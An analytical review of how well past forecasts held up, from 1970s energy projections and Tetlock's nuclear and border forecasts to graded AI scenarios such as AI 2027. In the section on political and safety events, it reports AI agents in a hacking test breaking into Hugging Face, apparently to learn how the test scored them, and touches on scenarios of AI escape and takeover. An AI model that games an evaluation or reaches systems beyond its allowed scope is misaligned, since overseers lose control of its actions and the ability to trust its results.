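Energy forecasts are easier to grade because they usually contain numbers. In 2002 Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey reviewed 1970s forecasts of US energy use in 2000. Actual use was at the very bottom of the forecast range. Most forecasters had not expected the economy to grow so much while using so much less energy for each dollar of output.

Some forecasts of American energy use in 2000 were less accurate than assuming no change from 1975. Energy use rose from about 72 quadrillion British thermal units in 1975 to about 99 in 2000, so assuming no change would have given an error of about 27. Any forecast above 126 missed by more than that, and some were well above 126. Craig and his colleagues drew on a government summary of published forecasts, which is safer than choosing notorious failures, but the summary may have left some forecasts out.

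One of the lowest estimates came from Amory Lovins, who argued in 1976 for a "soft path" of greater efficiency and small renewable sources. His total for 2000 was close, but he expected renewables to supply far more of it than they did. His forecast therefore looks less successful when graded on how the country reached that total as well as on the total itself.

Official agencies usually describe their main scenarios as the results of stated policies, not as forecasts. The International Energy Agency's scenarios repeatedly showed much slower growth in solar power than occurred. The agency could fairly defend a single scenario by saying that governments had adopted new policies, but repeated errors in the same direction give readers good reason to adjust the next one. Outside critics drew attention to solar because the errors were so large, so readers can't judge the overall accuracy of the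 agency's scenarios from this case.

The US Energy Information Administration regularly compares the main projections in its past annual outlooks with what happened. The agency grades its own work, but it publishes the figures, so others can check the comparison and add a baseline.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues used stronger baselines to score forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

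The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first was to always predict no change. The second was to give every country the same probability, equal to how often such changes actually occurred over the period. Nobody could have known that figure at the time, so the second rule had an unfair advantage. Lower Brier scores are still better, but the ones below run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, so always answering 50% earns 0.25.

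| Question and period | No change | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

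People beat both rules at 10 and 25 years, even though they spent only about a minute on each country. Specialists in nuclear weapons also beat other well-educated forecasters. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all over 25 years.

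However, the nuclear result depends on very few events, because India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every change in the data. Most of the other countries were easy to forecast, and 65% of all the forecasts in the study were zero.

The researchers also graded the answers themselves, though they checked whether disputed judgements affected the results. Treating India as a nuclear power from the start made almost no difference. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, the specialists' advantage grew slightly.

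The researchers picked slow-changing subjects and included only countries for which change was at least imaginable, so the questions were not a random sample of world politics. Long-range questions were a minor part of the original project, and Tetlock and colleagues describe their use as "sporadic" and "opportunistic". The study shows that some 25-year forecasts can be useful, but not what share of them are.

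The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the first ten years, specialists gave an average of 5% and other people 13%. Nobody used one in that period, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear attack would have reversed that result. For the full century, the averages were 40% and 42%, and nobody can finish scoring those forecasts until 2097.

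## How well have AI scenarios predicted events so far?

Several AI scenarios cover years that have passed, so people can compare them with events. The two checked most closely are Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and his team's *AI 2027*. Many scenario writers say they aren't making predictions, but Kokotajlo can't easily use that defence. He tried to make the essay as realistic as he could, and the AI Futures Project describes its goal for *AI 2027* as "predictive accuracy".

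### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay tells a story for each year from 2022 to 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through how the essay's predictions turned out with him.

Kokotajlo got the sequence of technical advances largely right. The language models of 2021 mainly predicted how a text would continue. He expected developers to train such a model to hold a conversation, then let it write notes to itself before answering, then have several copies share a task and review one another's work. These steps correspond to chatbots, reasoning models and today's AI agents. He also expected useful AI assistants in 2026. He predicted that the United States and China would struggle over chips in 2024, but that struggle began in 2022. He thinks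 he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

Kokotajlo did worse on factories and politics. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but nearly all of them were late and the shortage got worse. He also expected propaganda and censorship by AI to push American liberals and conservatives onto entirely separate software by 2026. He says he was probably wrong about this, though he points out that people who run propaganda bots don't publish their results.

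*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the essay's first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

(The evaluation prints totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, but its rows add up to 9 and 7.)

The share of predictions that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader thought the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated what AI could do.

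These grades are rough, and another grader could easily have reached different results. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The evaluation ranks Kokotajlo's prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among his most impressive, but Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones.

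A good score is also hard to define. *Predictions*, from the annual State of AI Report, lists 69 graded forecasts, of which 33 (48%) were hits. Kokotajlo scored 54% while looking up to three years ahead rather than one. But some of his predictions were easy, such as "the hype is building" in 2022, so the two percentages don't measure the same skill.

The essay may also be famous because its predictions turned out well, as with the war games people remember. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the essay's publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Nobody has collected all the similar essays from 2021, so we don't know how many were wrong. *AI 2027* is a better test in this respect, because it attracted supporters and critics before anyone knew how it would turn out.

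### Grading the first nine months of AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures progress with a *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half the scenario's speed.

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached only 74.5%, which was 19% of the predicted gain. A prediction of no change would have been closer, with an error of 2.5 percentage points instead of 10.5.

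By the end of the year the best score was 80.9%, so the team's prediction looks less bad if judged by the trend in scores. Flaws in the benchmark may also account for part of the shortfall. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed all of the flawed problems couldn't score more than about 84%. That would help explain why scores stopped short of 85%, but not why they were still below 75% in mid-2025.

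Other predictions did better:

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12), end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
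| AI agents sold as personal assistants | On sale, but not widely used | The same |

Lifland and Kokotajlo conclude that quantitative progress moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The qualitative grades are more generous. For example, the danger from biological weapons is graded as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for the higher level, and that a novice with better advice is still a long way from making a weapon. Lifland and Kokotajlo also note that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it, so its accuracy shows no foresight.

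### How the score depends on the scoring

The 65% figure comes from averaging categories, which gives Lifland and Kokotajlo between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. If they average the individual predictions instead, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

The difference arises because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. If, for example, those seven each scored 90% and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, each scored 60%, the average of the 15 predictions would be 74%. Averaging the five category scores instead would give 66%, because computing power would count as only one category.

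Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category because they are more uncertain about how capable AI will become with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. This is a good reason, and it is reassuring that their choice made their own scenario look less accurate.

The score for programming depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of programming task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a success rate of 80%. Actual time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of their April 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they published at the time, which contained an error that made the curve too steep.

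A strict scorer would use the published graph, because readers saw it and nobody could adjust it afterwards. The 1.04 figure is more useful for judging whether the reasoning behind the graph was sound. Lifland and Kokotajlo report both figures.

*Uplift*, which is how much AI tools speed up their users' work, presents a different problem. Suppose a scenario says that AI tools make researchers 1.3 times as fast today and will make them 1.6 times as fast in a year, but later evidence suggests that the true figure was 1.1 at the start and 1.3 at the end. Uplift then rose by 0.2 instead of 0.3, which is 67% of the predicted gain. But comparing the final 1.3 with the scenario's starting estimate of 1.3 would show no progress.

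Something similar happened to *AI 2027*, whose team had not yet seen METR's randomised trial, in which software developers took longer on tasks when allowed to use AI. The team later lowered its estimate of the uplift from AI in early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. In a reply to a critic on the website Second Thoughts, a team member explains that the resulting score of 17% mostly reflects this changed view of the level of uplift, not slow growth. A pace multiplier combines errors about the starting level with errors about growth, although only slow growth would be a reason to expect later milestones to keep slipping.

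### Turning a pace into dates

*AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025 and described a takeoff that ran through 2027, from AI that fully automates programming to superintelligence. The takeoff therefore began 21 months after publication and ended after 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these periods become 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, which gives a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. The other averages give different dates:

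| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

So the choice of average alone moves the start of the takeoff by almost a year. The choice between the two time-horizon scores would move it by about as much, from December 2026 with a score of 1.04 to late November 2027 with a score of 0.66.

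Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the result because they expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. This moved the estimated takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjustment is sensible, but it means they didn't think the pace measured in 2025 was enough on its own to date the takeoff.

The simple calculation assumes that AI will go through the same stages as in *AI 2027*, only later. It can't represent a future in which progress stops, or one in which AI becomes excellent at programming but stays poor at choosing research questions. A single speed already fits the 2025 results badly, because revenue was slightly ahead of schedule and SWE-bench scores were far behind. In the scenario, takeoff happens because AI speeds up AI research. If that speedup is late, high revenue can make up for it only by paying for more chips and staff.

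Before estimating the pace of events, Kokotajlo asks whether they are roughly on track or heading in a completely different direction. But he gives no rule for telling these apart, so a supporter could keep treating every departure from the scenario as a delay. The team could prevent this by naming in advance a few results that would show AI had diverged from the scenario, such as two years in which programming ability rises a great deal but uplift hardly changes.

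### The revision of August 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. They calculate that companies would build an "automated coder" in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give it up.

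Some of the increase may not reflect real progress, because the team also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very low SWE-bench result, and this alone would have raised the average. It also dropped computing predictions for late 2025, which may have lowered the average because most of them had been close to schedule.

Uplift was still well behind the other measures, and it remains very hard to estimate. Lifland and colleagues cite a later METR study that found tools made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave answers averaging 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo settled on 2 for the present. He thinks an automated coder would correspond to about 20, so his date depends on extending a trend through a range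 nobody has observed.

Kokotajlo found it striking that separate calculations based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons all gave roughly the same date for an automated coder, and that the 75% pace gave a similar one. But the same three people chose the inputs for all these calculations. They say they tried to choose them without looking at the results first, but accept that they may still have been biased towards the answers they already believed.

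The team's forecasts have also moved in both directions, so it is risky to judge the scenario by the latest one. In January 2026, shortly after the team had moved its dates later, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on an article in *The Guardian*, quoted critics who had expected this. Malcolm Murray, a specialist in AI risk management, said that AI still lacked many practical skills and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay large changes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Murray could still be right that society will change slowly, since an AI system can write software long before most companies reorganise around it.

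The August revision, the latest grading on the AI Futures Project blog, can't show whether the takeoff will happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to be confident either way about a takeoff in 2027.

### Political and safety events

Several events of 2026 resembled parts of *AI 2027* that many readers had found far-fetched. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes the main parallels. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's original timelines research but expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did.

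| In *AI 2027* | In reality | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026: the Defense Department hires the leading AI company directly | July 2025: Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon | Close, about half a year early |
| The government threatens to use the Defense Production Act to pool AI resources | The Pentagon threatens to use it to make Anthropic remove safety limits | Same law, different purpose |
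| May 2027: the leading company sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety | February 2026: the defence secretary labels Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a judge later blocks | Loose |
| January 2027: the company keeps its best model secret from all but a small group | April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, but gives only about 40 organisations access | Partial |
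| Mid-2026: China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | No sign of this by August 2026 | Miss |

The team foresaw that governments would take a close interest in AI companies and that safety would become a political dispute, but not who would be on each side. In the scenario, the leading company and the government work together, and individual employees are the ones under suspicion. In reality, the government tried to exclude a whole company because it wouldn't drop its conditions. FutureSearch treats the two as similar because in both cases officials saw concern about safety as disloyalty. This fairly describes the story's theme, but a government adviser who had prepared for the scenario's version would not have been ready for a lawsuit from a leading developer.

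The prediction about hacking is more impressive because it included a cause. *AI 2027* predicted that training a model to write software would also make it a good hacker. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company said this ability had emerged from general improvements in programming and reasoning.

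Reviewers disagree about whether this was early or late. FutureSearch compares it with a passage set in late 2025, which would make it a few months late. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), a summary by someone in Hamburg who monitors 53 of the scenario's predictions, matches it with a more advanced system from early 2027 and calls it about a year early. Graders have some freedom to choose the date because many passages in a long story could match the same event.

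In the scenario's January 2027, safety researchers find that the newest system could probably hack into servers and survive on its own if it escaped. In July 2026, real OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. The incident supports the scenario's account of what such systems can do, but is weaker evidence that they will try to survive or take control.

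According to the tracker's summary, risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. It counts 27 of the 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. But only 14 are confirmed, and another 13 are "emerging", a label that could cover both predictions that have nearly come true and ones that are slowly failing. The summary also describes most capability predictions as running behind, yet it lists only four predictions as "behind".

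Lifland and colleagues consider their forecast of public attention to AI their largest error. They had predicted how many Americans would name AI in a survey on the country's most important problems, but that number hardly changed. They suspect they chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. One reader replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, so the survey is more reliable than their impressions. The reader's argument is stronger unless another measure, such as the number of politicians who discuss AI risks, shows a clear rise.

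Lifland and colleagues also predicted that OpenBrain would by now be secure against major criminal groups and disloyal employees, and they don't think OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that standard. On China, the scenario was more accurate about technology than about politics. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind. One measure suggests a gap of about four months, though Lifland and colleagues think it may understate the gap.

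Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, made a related mistake about competition when it predicted that freely downloadable models would fall behind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls that prediction clearly wrong. It rates three of the essay's other main predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both predicted that the leaders would pull further ahead of their rivals than they have. This matters for policy because a government can restrain one clear leader more easily than several companies of similar strength.

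### Would extending a trend have done as well?

The simplest forecast to compare a scenario with is that recent trends will continue. A scenario that is no more accurate than this forecast has added little to people's ability to predict numbers. Nobody has made this comparison for the whole of *AI 2027*, but it is possible for some parts of the scenario.

*AI 2027* predicted revenue better than a simple extrapolation would have. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, so a forecaster who expected it to double or triple would have predicted between $11 billion and $16.5 billion for the end of 2025. *AI 2027* predicted $18 billion for its leading company, closer to the actual $20 billion. On SWE-bench, however, the earlier figures show that the scenario's prediction was less accurate than simply assuming no change.

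The accuracy of time-horizon forecasts depends on which trend the forecaster extends. According to METR's table of January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could complete 60-minute tasks half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, could do the same with 320-minute tasks. (METR has since corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%.) Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extending that trend would have given only 146 minutes. Assuming a doubling every four months would have given 285 minutes.

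Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
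| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was more accurate than an assumption of no change on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but much less accurate on public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. But tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew 4.8-fold.

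The forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench, but only 58% for revenue. The forecasters were therefore too confident about revenue and, if anything, slightly too cautious about SWE-bench.

The median forecasts did no better than chance on OpenAI's official risk levels. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for hacking, 65% for AI that acts on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biologists also greatly underestimated how much AI would help with biological tasks.

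People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. This limits what the good results for *AI 2027* can show. Two forecasters may agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether AI will soon automate research, if one thinks the tests leave out most of what researchers do.

Other reviews have found that forecasters usually underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back over 18 months and concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own March 2025 estimates of what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued were also too low.

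*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten forecasts from January, including another that underestimated AI progress. Its author had doubted that AI without special training would play *Pokémon* or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one *Pokémon* game in May after months of play, and a newer Claude model finished another in June in about 50 hours.

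The designers of Intelligence Rising also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. They deliberately exaggerated the pace of progress in the game, and later judged that this pace was closer to reality than their own estimates. This is a general judgement rather than a score on dated predictions, so it can't show how accurate the pace was. The match was also partly luck, because they had not meant the faster pace as a forecast. But it is a good reason for designers to include at least one future that seems too fast to them.
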